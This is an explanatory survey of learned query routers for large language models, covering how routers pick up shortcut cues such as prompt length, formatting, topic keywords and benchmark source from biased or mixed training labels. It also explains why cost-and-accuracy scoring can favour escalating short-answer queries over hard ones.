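# Shortcut features in learned query routers: length, formatting and topic keywords

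## What a query router predicts and what counts as a shortcut

A query router is a model or rule that reads a user's prompt and picks which large language model will answer it, before any of them starts writing. Operators use routers mainly to save money, because prices differ widely, even between models from the same developer. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, which cost $1.25 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), and Claude 3 Opus, which cost $75. The cheaper model can answer many prompts just as well, so a router that sends only the rest to the more expensive model can cut the bill with little loss of quality.

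A query router chooses a model using only the prompt. *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and the system passes the query to a larger model if the answer looks inadequate. A prompt's length, layout and vocabulary are much easier to measure than whether a particular model will answer it correctly, and a router can reach a respectable score by sorting prompts on these surface features.

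Three claims about such surface cues need separate evidence: that a rule using only these cues can match current routers, that current routers depend on them, and that this dependence is harmful.

### From prompt to chosen model

The simplest router chooses between a weak model, cheap and less capable, and a strong model, expensive and more capable. To escalate a query is to send it to the strong model. One of the routers that Ong and colleagues built shows the steps. The prompt first goes through an encoder, in this case the small language network BERT, which turns the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. The operator has chosen a threshold α beforehand,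 and the rule is:

escalate the query if P(strong model wins | query) ≥ α

With α at 0.6, a prompt that scores 0.7 goes to the strong model and a prompt that scores 0.5 goes to the weak one. Raising α saves money and lowers quality. The router does not attempt the task. Its only input is the prompt's embedding, so the decision can't use any information the encoder leaves out. Some routers reverse the scale. *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024), for example, sends queries with high scores to the small model.

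A roster, the set of models a router may choose from, can hold many more than two. The usual rule then picks the model i with the highest value of

q̂ᵢ − λ · ĉᵢ

where q̂ᵢ is the predicted quality of model i's answer to this query (usually its probability of being correct), ĉᵢ is the predicted cost, and λ is a weight that the operator sets. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, accordingly divide most routers into a predictor, which supplies the scores, and a selector, which takes the maximum. With two models the rule turns back into a threshold: the strong model wins when q̂(strong) − q̂(weak) exceeds λ times the difference in cost. The quantity on the left is the predicted benefit of escalating, and the cost on the right has side effects of its own.

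Routers differ mostly in how they make the prediction. Correctness classifiers estimate the probability that each available model will answer the query correctly. Preference routers learn from people's choices between two answers. Ong and colleagues used about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two anonymous models. Nearest-neighbour routers find the training queries whose embeddings are closest to the new query's and pick the model that did best on them. Clustering routers sort the training queries into groups in advance and assign one model to each group.

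Nearest-neighbour and clustering routers choose a model purely by how similar a query is to other queries. A clustering router sends an easy and a hard question in the same group to the same model. Varangot-Reille and colleagues report that relying on a single neighbour often does worse than chance, but averaging over several corrects much of this. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) finds that a simple nearest-neighbour router matches or beats more complex learned ones. Routing by similarity can therefore work well, at least on benchmarks, so it matters which features make queries count as similar.

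### Difficulty, escalation gain and appearance

A router's score might track the query's difficulty, the gain from escalating it to a stronger model, or surface features of the prompt such as length, formatting and topic keywords. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty as the share of a fixed set of models that answer the query wrongly. If 13 of 26 models fail, the difficulty is 0.5. Escalation gain is the strong model's chance of answering correctly minus the weak model's chance.

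Escalation gain is the one that matters for average quality under a fixed budget of strong-model calls. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteLMT*, show this for machine translation, and the argument carries over to other tasks. Let z be 1 when the router escalates a query and 0 when it does not, and let g be the gain on that query. Then

average quality = average quality of the weak model + average of (z · g)

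The first term does not depend on the router. A router that may escalate 30% of queries maximizes the second term by choosing the 30% with the largest gain g. The formula does not include difficulty. If both models fail on a query, its gain is zero, so escalating it to the strong model does not improve the result.

Luo and colleagues also compared two idealised routers with a 30% budget. One selected sentences by the true gain from using the strong model, and the other by how poor the small model's translation truly was. The selected sentences improved by 19.48 points on an automatic quality score with the first router and by 16.73 with the second. Knowing exactly where the small model does badly is therefore useful, but less useful than knowing where the strong model would help.

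A router with a fixed quality threshold can make worse mistakes. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example with two types of request that are equally common and cost the same to escalate. Escalation raises quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on type 1 and from 0.81 to 1.00 on type 2. A router that escalates whenever the weak model's quality is below 0.80 escalates type 1, for a gain of 0.01, and misses the gain of 0.19 on type 2.

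In the literature, "difficulty" often refers to something closer to gain. Ding and colleagues use the term "difficulty", but they call a query easy when the small model's answer is about as good as the large model's, and they point out that such a query may not be easy to answer. By that definition, a question that no model can answer is easy. Training labels also differ in whether they reflect gain or difficulty. *CARROT* (2025) describes two baseline methods. One counts the expensive model as the winner only when it alone is right, which matches gain. The other also counts it as the winner when both models are wrong, which is closer to difficulty.

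A few invented prompts show how the three can differ. Massa and Cristofanilli (2026) note in *Brick*, a report on their own router, that a single line can pose an unsolved problem and that pages of boilerplate can surround a trivial task. The first two prompts are based on this idea.

| Prompt | Look | Difficulty | Escalation gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line asking for a proof of a conjecture that no model on the roster can prove | Short, plain | Very high | About zero: both models fail |
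| A ten-page contract, with a request to change the date at the top | Long, formal | Very low | About zero: both succeed |
| "Find the cardinality of the union of two disjoint sets of orders 7 and 5" | Short, technical | Very low | About zero: the answer is 12 |
| A short puzzle in everyday words that the strong model usually solves and the weak one usually misses | Short, plain | Middling | Large |

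A router that escalates long prompts picks the contract, one that escalates technical vocabulary picks the sum, and one that ranks prompts by difficulty picks the conjecture first. Only a router that tracks escalation gain, meaning how much the stronger model would improve the answer, picks the puzzle, which looks much like the conjecture.

### When a cue becomes a shortcut

The general account of shortcuts comes from research on image and text classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In one demonstration, a network learned to classify images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well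 on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their location instead of their shape.

For a router, a shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right routing decision in the training data but fails within a topic or when traffic changes. Wang and colleagues describe how a router can learn to send all mathematics questions, even trivial ones, to the strong model because those in its training set tend to be hard. The router appears to work well on test traffic with a similar mix of topics. But on a homework site for ten-year-olds, where nearly every prompt is simple arithmetic, it would send nearly everything to the strong model. Even on the original traffic, the cue doesn't help the router tell easy mathematics questions from hard ones.

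Under this definition, whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the conditions, so the same cue can serve one operator well and mislead another. The definition also limits what ordinary testing can reveal. Location, shape and the number of white pixels all separated the stars from the moons in the original arrangement, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that no test on similar data can show which of them a network uses. Likewise, a router can score well in distribution, meaning on the kinds of query it was trained on, whether it has learned to predict escalation gain or to recognise mathematics. The two routers would perform differently out of distribution, on kinds of query absent from their training.

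Surface cues can still be useful. Cows usually do stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues trace many shortcuts to natural relationships like this one. Mathematics is on average harder for a model than small talk. A long input can itself make errors more likely, because the model has more material to find and combine. Elbakoury and colleagues list task type and the amount of context among the signals that production systems use, but they call message length an unreliable proxy. For example, answering the four-word question "Is this contract valid?" may require a lawyer's knowledge, while pulling every email address out of a long document requires very little.

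In Luo and colleagues' translation experiment, a router that sent a random 30% of sentences to the larger model gained 5.83 points on those sentences. Ranking sentences by length raised the gain to 9.35, and the trained router reached 12.13. Length thus captured more than half of the trained router's advantage over random selection. This result may overstate how useful length is for other tasks. A translator has to render every word of its input, so the length of a text closely tracks the amount of work, which is seldom true of queries to a general chatbot.

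### Which cues are at issue

Prompt length is the simplest cue. Formatting covers layout, such as bullet points, code blocks and lettered answer options. Topic keywords are words that mark a subject, such as "theorem" or "plaintiff". A prompt template is the fixed wording a benchmark puts around each question, and it can reveal which benchmark or dataset a query came from. A router that detects this source can use its average result regardless of the question's content.

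Expected answer length is separate from prompt length, and the two often differ. A one-line request for a proof may produce several pages, while a forty-page report followed by "who signed this?" needs only a name as an answer. Wang and colleagues compute expected answer length as the average number of output tokens that the models in their set generate for a query. A router has only the prompt, so it must predict this number.

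Answer length correlates fairly closely with query difficulty. On their 800 evaluation queries, Wang and colleagues found an association of +0.52 by Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which runs from −1 to +1. This value means that, excluding ties, the query with the longer answer was also the harder one in 76% of pairs. The figure is not evidence about prompt length, so it does not support a router that favours long prompts.

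### The random router and the oracle router

Any router that sends some queries to a better model will beat the weak model on its own, so researchers need a baseline with the same cost as the learned router. A random router provides this by choosing between the two models without reading the prompt, with probabilities set to match that cost. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of queries correctly at $1 per thousand queries, and the strong model answers 80% correctly at $11. A random router that sends half the queries to each costs $6 per thousand on average and gets 70% right. A learned router that gets 69% right at the same cost is worse than random routing.

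Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) introduced this baseline in *RouterBench*. They called it the Zero router and built it from the best available mixture of models at each price. They count a router as significant only if it beats that mixture. On the measure Ong and colleagues use, a random router must send half its calls to the strong model to recover half of the quality gap between the weak and strong models. They plot a learned router that recovers half the gap by sending about 37% of its calls to GPT-4 and the rest to the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B.

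A router can predict accurate probabilities and still do no better than this baseline. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine traffic in which the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%, with nothing to distinguish one request from another. A router that predicts 0.90 for the cheap model on every request is perfectly calibrated, but it can only choose between the models at random. To reach 98% accuracy, it must send 88.9% of traffic to the expensive model. Even if that model costs 25 times as much, routing reduces the total bill by a factor of only 1.12.

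The oracle router sets the upper limit on routing accuracy. For each query it picks a model that answers correctly, if one exists, and Hu and colleagues' version picks the cheapest when several do equally well. Its accuracy is the share of queries that at least one model on the roster gets right. On the 5,504 test queries of Massa and Cristofanilli, the best of three models answered 75.02% correctly and the oracle 83.25%, because the two cheaper models solved 453 queries that the best one failed. The "difficulty oracle" of Wang and colleagues is different, because it is given each query's difficulty but may still choose a model that fails.

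No real router can match the oracle, which picks a model after seeing the graded answers. Some of the oracle's lead could be luck, because it gets full credit for a query if any model happens to guess right. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by sampling ten answers per model and taking the majority result, and the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Most of the lead therefore reflects stable differences between models on particular queries. The oracle's score doesn't show how much of that lead is predictable from the prompt alone.

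## How surface cues enter a router through its training data

A router learns from prompts labeled with how the available models did on them. Any feature of a prompt that correlates with the label helps the router predict it. Some of these correlations reflect what the models can do, while others come from how the answers were graded or which prompts ended up in the training set together. Builders have mostly used three kinds of label: graded correctness on benchmarks, human votes between two answers, and scores from an automatic judge.

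### Graded answers

For a question with a known answer, the builder runs both models and compares each reply with the answer key. In *Meta-Router*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) set the label to +1 when only the expensive model is right, −1 when only the cheap one is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. This label is the escalation gain measured on a single attempt.

Grading against an answer key doesn't depend on bullet points or length, so style has little chance to affect this label. The problem is the choice of questions. They need checkable answers, so in practice builders pool benchmarks. The router in *MixLLM* (2025), for instance, learned from RouterBench, which contains 36,497 queries from eight datasets with graded replies from 11 models. Weak models fail much more often on some benchmarks than on others, so the dataset a query came from is a good clue to its label.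 Zhang and colleagues add that queries with clear standard answers may not represent what people ask in daily practice.

A small number of graded answers can change a router considerably. Ong and colleagues trained four routers on Chatbot Arena votes alone and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The routers did about as well as random routing and had to send 45% to 56% of calls to GPT-4 to recover half the quality gap. After the researchers added about 1,500 graded questions from MMLU's validation set, less than 2% of the training data, the routers had to send only 35% to 41%.

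They attribute the improvement to training data that now resembled the test, and they report that routers generally did better on benchmarks closer to their training set. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) computed the same similarity score for its own test sets and did not find that trend. The result doesn't show what the routers learned from the extra questions. They may have learned to recognize hard questions, or only how often each subject needs GPT-4. The 1,500 questions cover 57 subjects, or about 26 per subject, which is enough to estimate those averages roughly, and a router that knew only the averages would also have improved.

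### Human votes

Votes cover the open-ended requests that have no answer key. To turn Arena votes into router labels, Ong and colleagues had to group models, because any two models had met in fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons on average, far too few to train on. They sorted the 64 models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, then treated the top two tiers as the strong model and the third as the weak one. They dropped prompts shorter than 16 characters, which left about 65,000 comparisons, and discarded the answers. Each training example therefore holds only a prompt and the winner's identity, with no record of whether a voter preferred an answer because it was longer.

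Voters do seem to prefer longer answers. The evidence comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena. The site's ranking gives each model a strength β and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends on the difference. LMSYS added style terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · x)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, x lists the style differences between the two answers, and γ contains the fitted weight of each difference. LMSYS measured every style difference as a proportion, (A − B)/(A + B), so the gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts as large, while the gap between 500 and 520 counts as almost none.

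In LMSYS's regression, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation puts length on a scale of standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time between two equally strong models. Markdown looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the regression, and the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for formatting is therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more of it.

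A preference of 56 to 44 is modest in a single vote, but it moved some models a long way in the ranking. With both length and markdown controlled, the small, cheap models Grok-2-mini and GPT-4o-mini were among those that fell furthest, from 6th to 18th and from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In router training, votes like these would make a weak model look better than it is if its answers were longer than the strong model's, and worse if they were shorter. Ong and colleagues also based their model tiers on leaderboard scores, so style could have influenced which models counted as strong.

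LMSYS warn that their analysis is observational. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so part of the weight on length may reflect substance. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji counts and emotional tone to the cues considered for Chatbot Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and markdown. Loading time is a difficult cue for routing because cheap models usually respond faster.

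### Judges and automatic scores

Human votes are slow to collect, so many builders have a language model compare the answers instead. Ong and colleagues obtained about 120,000 such labels for around $700. They took prompts from a public dataset that already included GPT-4's replies, generated replies from the weaker Mixtral, and asked GPT-4 to pick the better one. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, adding these labels helped more than anything else they tried. Their best router then had to send only 13% of calls to GPT-4 to recover half the quality gap between the two models, down from 25% with votes alone.

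The judge in this procedure was also one of the models being compared. Ong and colleagues followed recommended practice for reducing the judge's bias, but self-preference persists in newer models. In September 2026 Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. MT Bench is also scored by a language-model judge, so a router that had learned a judge's preferences could have scored higher on that test without serving users better.

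LLM judges prefer longer answers, as people do, and their preference appears to be stronger. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fitted a statistical model to a judge's preferences and used it to predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. This correction raised the rank correlation between the judge's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's human voters also prefer long answers, so the closer match suggests that the judge's preference for length was stronger than theirs. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) found in controlled experiments that length affects judges' preferences through the amount of information an answer contains, which would make some of the preference reasonable.

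Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that language-model judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports higher ratings for answers with factual errors than for answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made the language-model judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings, so replacing a language-model judge with paid raters does not necessarily remove the bias.

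A reward model, a network trained on past preferences to score a single answer, can carry the biases in those preferences into new labels. Ong and colleagues raise this objection to Zooter, an earlier router trained on labels from a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* found that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that less than 1% biased data in a training set is enough to introduce a significant bias.

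The cheapest labels come from automatic text-quality scores. Ding and colleagues chose one called BARTScore over GPT-based ranking for its low cost and its ability to separate close answers. They had each model answer every training query ten times, and set the label to the share of comparisons in which the small model scored at least as well as the large one. Repeated sampling removes much of the random variation in the label, but not systematic errors in the score. *RouteNLP* (2026) used a related measure, BERTScore, to label generation tasks. It found that BERTScore exaggerates quality differences but still identifies the queries on which people prefer the expensive model, which can be enough for a router that only needs a yes or no.

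### From a biased label to a biased router

Under a fixed budget, bias in the labels can change which queries a router escalates only if the bias varies between queries. Write the average label for a query q as g(q) + b(q), where g is the true gain from escalating and b is the error that grading adds. If b is the same for every query, the router's scores all shift by the same amount and keep their order, so an operator who escalates the top 30% still escalates the same queries. Even GPT-4's bias toward its own answers would not affect this choice if it were uniform.

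The bias does damage when it varies from query to query and the router can predict the variation from the prompt. Suppose the strong and weak models are equally good. When asked to explain something, the strong model writes an answer one standard deviation longer and, by LMSYS's estimate, wins 56% of votes. When asked for a single fact, both models reply in one line and split the votes evenly. A router trained on these votes will learn to send prompts containing "explain" to the strong model, although this gains nothing because the voters were reacting to the length of the answer.

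Zhang and colleagues come closest to observing this. They collected replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B to the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a benchmark with detailed scoring rubrics written by physicians. GPT-5-mini then judged every pair of replies in two ways. It scored each reply using the rubrics, and the difference in scores served as the gold standard. It also stated which reply was better without seeing the rubrics. After the researchers put both measures on a common scale, the preferences stated without rubrics favored Gemini more, on average, than the rubric scores did.

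Zhang and colleagues then trained routers on each kind of label and tested them against the rubric scores. A router trained on preferences alone improved little on random routing. Adding as many as 1,000 rubric-based labels without distinguishing them from the preference labels did not help much either. Subtracting the average bias from every preference label gave about the same result as mixing, as one would expect if a uniform bias is harmless and the errors come from how the bias varies across queries. Routers did better when the researchers estimated the bias separately for each query and corrected for it. The experiment's main weakness is that a language model applied the rubrics. The researchers defend this by citing an earlier finding that GPT-4.1 with rubrics roughly matched expert grading.

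There is direct evidence that biased preference labels can ruin a router, but the claim that length or markdown is responsible is an inference. Zhang and colleagues did not measure which features of the replies swayed the judge, and LMSYS did not train a router. The inference is plausible, but the size of the effect on routing decisions is unknown.

In February 2026 Arena released Max, a public router that uses more than 5 million votes to pick a model for each prompt. Arena's *Introducing Max* reports that a version of it took first place on the site's overall leaderboard. That leaderboard is also based on votes, so first place shows that Max pleases voters but is weak evidence that it sends people to the more accurate model.

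### Why mixed training data reward recognising the source

Perfect labels would still leave a router with a reason to rely on surface cues. Let the label y be 1 if a query needs the strong model, meaning that the weak model fails and the strong one succeeds, and 0 otherwise. When the training set mixes several sources, the variance of the label splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between source averages + average variance within sources

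A router that recognises only the source can account for all of the between-source part. To reduce the rest, it has to tell apart queries from the same source.

Suppose a router's training data contains 1,000 mathematics queries, of which 60% need the strong model, and 1,000 writing queries, of which 10% do. Overall, 35% need it, so a router that predicts 0.35 for every query has a mean squared error of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. A router that recognises only the topic can predict 0.6 for mathematics and 0.1 for writing. Its mean squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on mathematics and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on writing, which averages 0.165, or 27% less.

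That 27% is also the easiest part to learn. Words such as "equation" and "triangle" recur in hundreds of prompts, and a hundred labelled mathematics queries are enough to estimate the 60% with a standard error of about five percentage points. The details that make one equation harder than another seldom repeat, and some of the variance within a topic comes from random variation in the models' answers, which no router could predict. Wang and colleagues observe that a query's source is easier to predict than its difficulty. Prompt templates make the source even easier to predict, so some researchers remove them before testing.

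A router that has learned only the topic would give every mathematics query a score of 0.6 and every writing query 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it would send all the mathematics queries to the strong model and all the writing queries to the weak one. It would be right about 600 mathematics queries and 900 writing queries, or 1,500 of the 2,000. The operator would overpay for 400 easy mathematics queries, and 100 people with hard writing tasks would get the weak model.

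This router looks good on an ordinary benchmark. A random router that also escalates half the traffic makes the right choice on 1,000 queries. Given one query that needs the strong model and one that does not, the topic router scores the first higher 77% of the time, counting ties as half. If both queries come from the same topic, their scores are always equal, so the figure is 50%. The router's whole advantage over guessing therefore comes from pairs of queries from different topics.

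If the traffic then changes so that only 10% of the mathematics queries need the strong model, perhaps because a school has signed up, the router still escalates all of them.

| Rule | Right when 60% of the mathematics needs the strong model | Right when 10% does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalate all mathematics | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Escalate a random half of all queries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always use the weak model | 1,300 | 1,800 |

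The topic router no longer does better than random routing, and always choosing the weak model now beats it by 800 queries. The router recognises mathematics as well as it did before, but both topics now have the same average, so the between-topic variance is zero and the topic carries no information about the label.

The size of the between-source part depends on decisions that builders make for other reasons. Ding and colleagues, for example, drew their 10,000 training queries from a collection built from four public datasets because they wanted a router that would work across many tasks. But each added source whose average differs from the rest makes identifying sources more useful to the router. *RouteNLP* also sets a different pass mark for each task, based on the needs of its business customers. Answers must reach an F1 score (a measure that balances missed items against false alarms)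 of 0.92 for sorting customer-service requests, but only 0.88 for classifying legal clauses. Raising a task's pass mark makes more of its queries count as needing a better model, even if the queries and models stay the same. The router receives the task type as an input alongside the text, so it can learn these differences directly.

Ding and colleagues also had the opposite problem, a label with hardly any variance. When they paired a small model, FLAN-T5, with the far stronger Llama 2 13B, the small model never matched the large one in their samples on almost 90% of queries. A router trained on these labels barely beat random routing. They then relaxed the label so that the small model passed if it came within a margin t of the large one, and chose the t that spread the labels as far apart as possible. With 40% of queries going to the small model, quality dropped by 10.3%, compared with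 13.1% for the best router trained on unrelaxed labels. However, the rule for choosing t doesn't distinguish spread within a dataset from spread between datasets, so a margin that separates one dataset from another can score as well as one that separates easy queries from hard ones.

### Learning from logged decisions

It is hard to correct these mistakes with live traffic because a deployed router sends each query to only one model and logs only that model's outcome. Benchmark training sets usually have full feedback, meaning that every candidate model has answered every query.

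In the school example, the log records the strong model's answers to mathematics questions and the weak model's answers to writing tasks, but no weak-model answers to mathematics questions. Suppose the strong model gets 95% of the mathematics questions right. The weak model might have done just as well or failed every one, and the log would be the same. The operator therefore can't see the fall from 60% to 10% and keeps overpaying.

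Careless retraining can entrench the error. If the operator treats every successful answer as proof that the router chose well, the log adds 950 examples in which the strong model is labelled the right choice for mathematics, and training on them will strengthen the router's rule. Fitting a separate predictor of success for each model avoids this mistake, but the weak model's predictor is trained only on writing queries and has to extrapolate to mathematics. A router that does respond to difficulty distorts the log differently. It sends the weak model the queries that look easy, so that model's recorded success rate is higher than it would be on all traffic.

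The standard statistical remedy is to randomize some routing decisions. If the router sends a random 5% of mathematics queries to the weak model, 1,000 queries yield 50 weak-model answers, which can show whether the weak model rarely or usually needs replacing. To estimate the weak model's average on all the traffic, the analyst divides each of its logged outcomes by the probability that the router would choose it for that query, so each of the 50 answers counts for 20. This is impossible if the router always escalates mathematics, because the probability is then zero. Randomizing also gives some users worse answers. While 60% of the mathematics queries still needed the strong model, about 30 of those 50 users would have received a worse answer.

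In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router on records of this kind, in which only the deployed model's outcome is known. They criticise the usual two-step design, which predicts each model's quality and cost and then chooses, because prediction errors compound. Their method trains the choice directly to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best available decision. Zhang and colleagues class this work among studies that use benchmarks with verifiable answers, so it shows what can be learned from partial records when the outcomes are reliable. A live service often has to infer the outcome from a thumbs-up or a repeated question, which reintroduces the biases of human preference.

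Random exploration also favours coarse cues. Fifty answers from the weak model are enough to show that most mathematics questions no longer need the strong model, and the router can then switch the whole topic to the weak one. But fifty answers are far too few to identify the 10% of questions that still need the strong model.

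## Why scoring by cost and accuracy favours short answers over hard questions

The usual way of scoring routers can reward them for ignoring difficulty, even when their predictions are perfect. Researchers usually plot a router's average accuracy against its average cost, and call it Pareto-efficient if no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that a router can do well on this measure by escalating queries with short answers rather than the hardest ones, and by recognising which benchmark a query came from.

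The familiar rule of picking the model with the highest q̂ᵢ − λ · ĉᵢ (predicted quality minus weighted cost) maximises this score. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) prove that no other rule achieves higher quality on the same average budget, provided the predictions are accurate and the router breaks ties at random in the right proportion. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derive the corresponding threshold on escalation gain for a two-model cascade.

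### How the gain changes with difficulty

To work out which queries this rule escalates, Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. In the version for routers, which *IRT-Router* (2025) sets out, language models take the place of the test-takers and queries take the place of the test items. Each model has an ability θ and each query a difficulty d on the same scale, and

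P(correct) = σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the query's difficulty succeeds half the time. Researchers estimate ability and difficulty from a table of which models answered which queries correctly. *VDAR-Router* (2026), for example, estimates both together on training queries, then holds the abilities fixed while estimating the difficulty of test queries. When Wang and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to their 26 language models, its predicted pass rates closely matched the observed ones. Ranking the queries by fitted difficulty also gives the same order as ranking them by the share of models that fail them.

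If the strong model has ability θ₁ and the weak model θ₂, the escalation gain is

gain(d) = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

With abilities of 2 and 0, the formula gives these values:

| Difficulty | Weak model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Escalation gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

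The gain is largest when the query's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, at d = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. As queries get harder, the weak model's success rate falls faster at first, so the gain grows. Past the midpoint, the strong model's rate falls faster and the gain shrinks. The gain approaches zero for very easy queries, where both models succeed, and for very hard ones, where both fail.

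If every escalation costs the same, the best router therefore escalates only queries within a window of difficulties around the midpoint. With a threshold of 0.38 on the gain, it escalates queries between difficulty 0 and 2. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 widens the window to between −2 and 4. A router that followed this policy perfectly could show almost no correlation between a query's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model, because it would leave both the easiest and the hardest queries with the weak model. A weak correlation with difficulty therefore does not by itself show that a router is making mistakes.

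The position of the window depends on the strong model's ability. If that rises from 2 to 6, the peak moves to difficulty 3, and escalating a query of difficulty 4 now gains more (0.86) than escalating one of difficulty 1 (0.72). Escalating the hardest queries first is then close to the best policy, unless many queries are harder still. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a related result, that ranking queries by the first model's chance of failure is optimal if the second model is equally likely to be right on all of them. Whether the hardest queries are a poor use of money therefore depends on how often the strong model fails them, which has to be measured.

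### Escalating one fifth of the queries at a time

Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting their 800 evaluation queries by difficulty, then sending one band of 20% to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. They do not name the two models beside the results, but judging by the accuracies, they were probably gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, at low reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at high effort. The paper uses the same pair to illustrate this curve elsewhere. Their other cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gets about 81% right by itself, well above the results here.

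Escalating the queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave an accuracy 6.3 percentage points higher than escalating the hardest fifth, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. Both policies escalate 160 queries, and the difference is about 50 more correct answers.

Escalating the hardest fifth was also expensive. It brought overall accuracy to 61.1% for about $69 per thousand queries, whereas random routing between the same two models reaches that accuracy for about $29, going by the paper's figures. Wang and colleagues also had their difficulty oracle escalate the hardest queries first. With a budget of $40 per thousand queries, it scored 6.4 points below random routing. When Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced gpt-oss-20b, the difference between the same policy and random routing was within noise, because Flash and Opus 5 are almost equally accurate.

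The gain curve explains only part of this loss. The random-routing figures imply that gpt-oss-20b alone answers about 55.5% of queries correctly, so escalating the hardest fifth added five to six points to accuracy. Escalating a random fifth would have added about the same, since Opus 5 leads gpt-oss-20b by roughly 27 points overall. Hardest-first escalation lost to random routing at equal cost because the hardest queries also tend to have the longest answers.

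The experiment is slightly biased because the difficulty scores come from the same graded answers as the accuracies. A query that all 26 models failed always falls at the hard end with a measured gain of zero, even if Opus 5 would have solved it on a second try. But each model contributes less than 4% of a query's difficulty score, and the drop from one band to the next is large. The result also held on an earlier set of 20 models and on two of three public datasets. The exception was RouterBench, where escalating the second-hardest fifth of queries from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 did not significantly beat escalating the hardest fifth.

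### Why a budget in dollars favours short answers

Each correct answer adds the same amount to a router's accuracy, but longer answers cost more because providers charge by length. When a router chooses between two models, scoring by cost and accuracy therefore ranks queries by how much the more expensive model raises the chance of a correct answer per dollar of extra cost.

Suppose the strong model charges $20 per million output tokens and the weak model is free. A 500-token answer from the strong model then costs 1 cent and a 10,000-token answer costs 20 cents. Suppose also that escalation raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.2 on short-answer queries and by 0.5 on long-answer queries. With $2, the operator can escalate 200 short-answer queries and expect 40 more correct answers, or escalate 10 long-answer queries and expect five more. If λ is 10 per dollar, a short-answer query scores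 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the router escalates it. A long-answer query scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the router sends it to the weak model. The router would do this even if escalation were certain to turn a wrong answer into a right one, because the score would be 1 − 2 = −1.

Wang and colleagues repeated their band experiment with queries sorted by expected answer length. Sending the fifth with the shortest expected answers to the stronger model gave 59.5% accuracy for $1.03 per thousand queries. This was 1.6 points less accurate than escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. They use the term "accuracy hacking" for a router calling the stronger model when doing so is cheapest. Because queries with longer answers tend to be harder, such a router also tends to escalate easier queries.

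Escalating queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of answer length also beat escalating the hardest fifth, at 46% of the cost. Those answers are longer than most, so this comparison is weak evidence for favouring short ones. It mainly shows that escalating the hardest fifth was poor value for money. The pattern for length recurred on the other datasets except RouterBench, which consists mostly of multiple-choice questions and has little variation in answer length.

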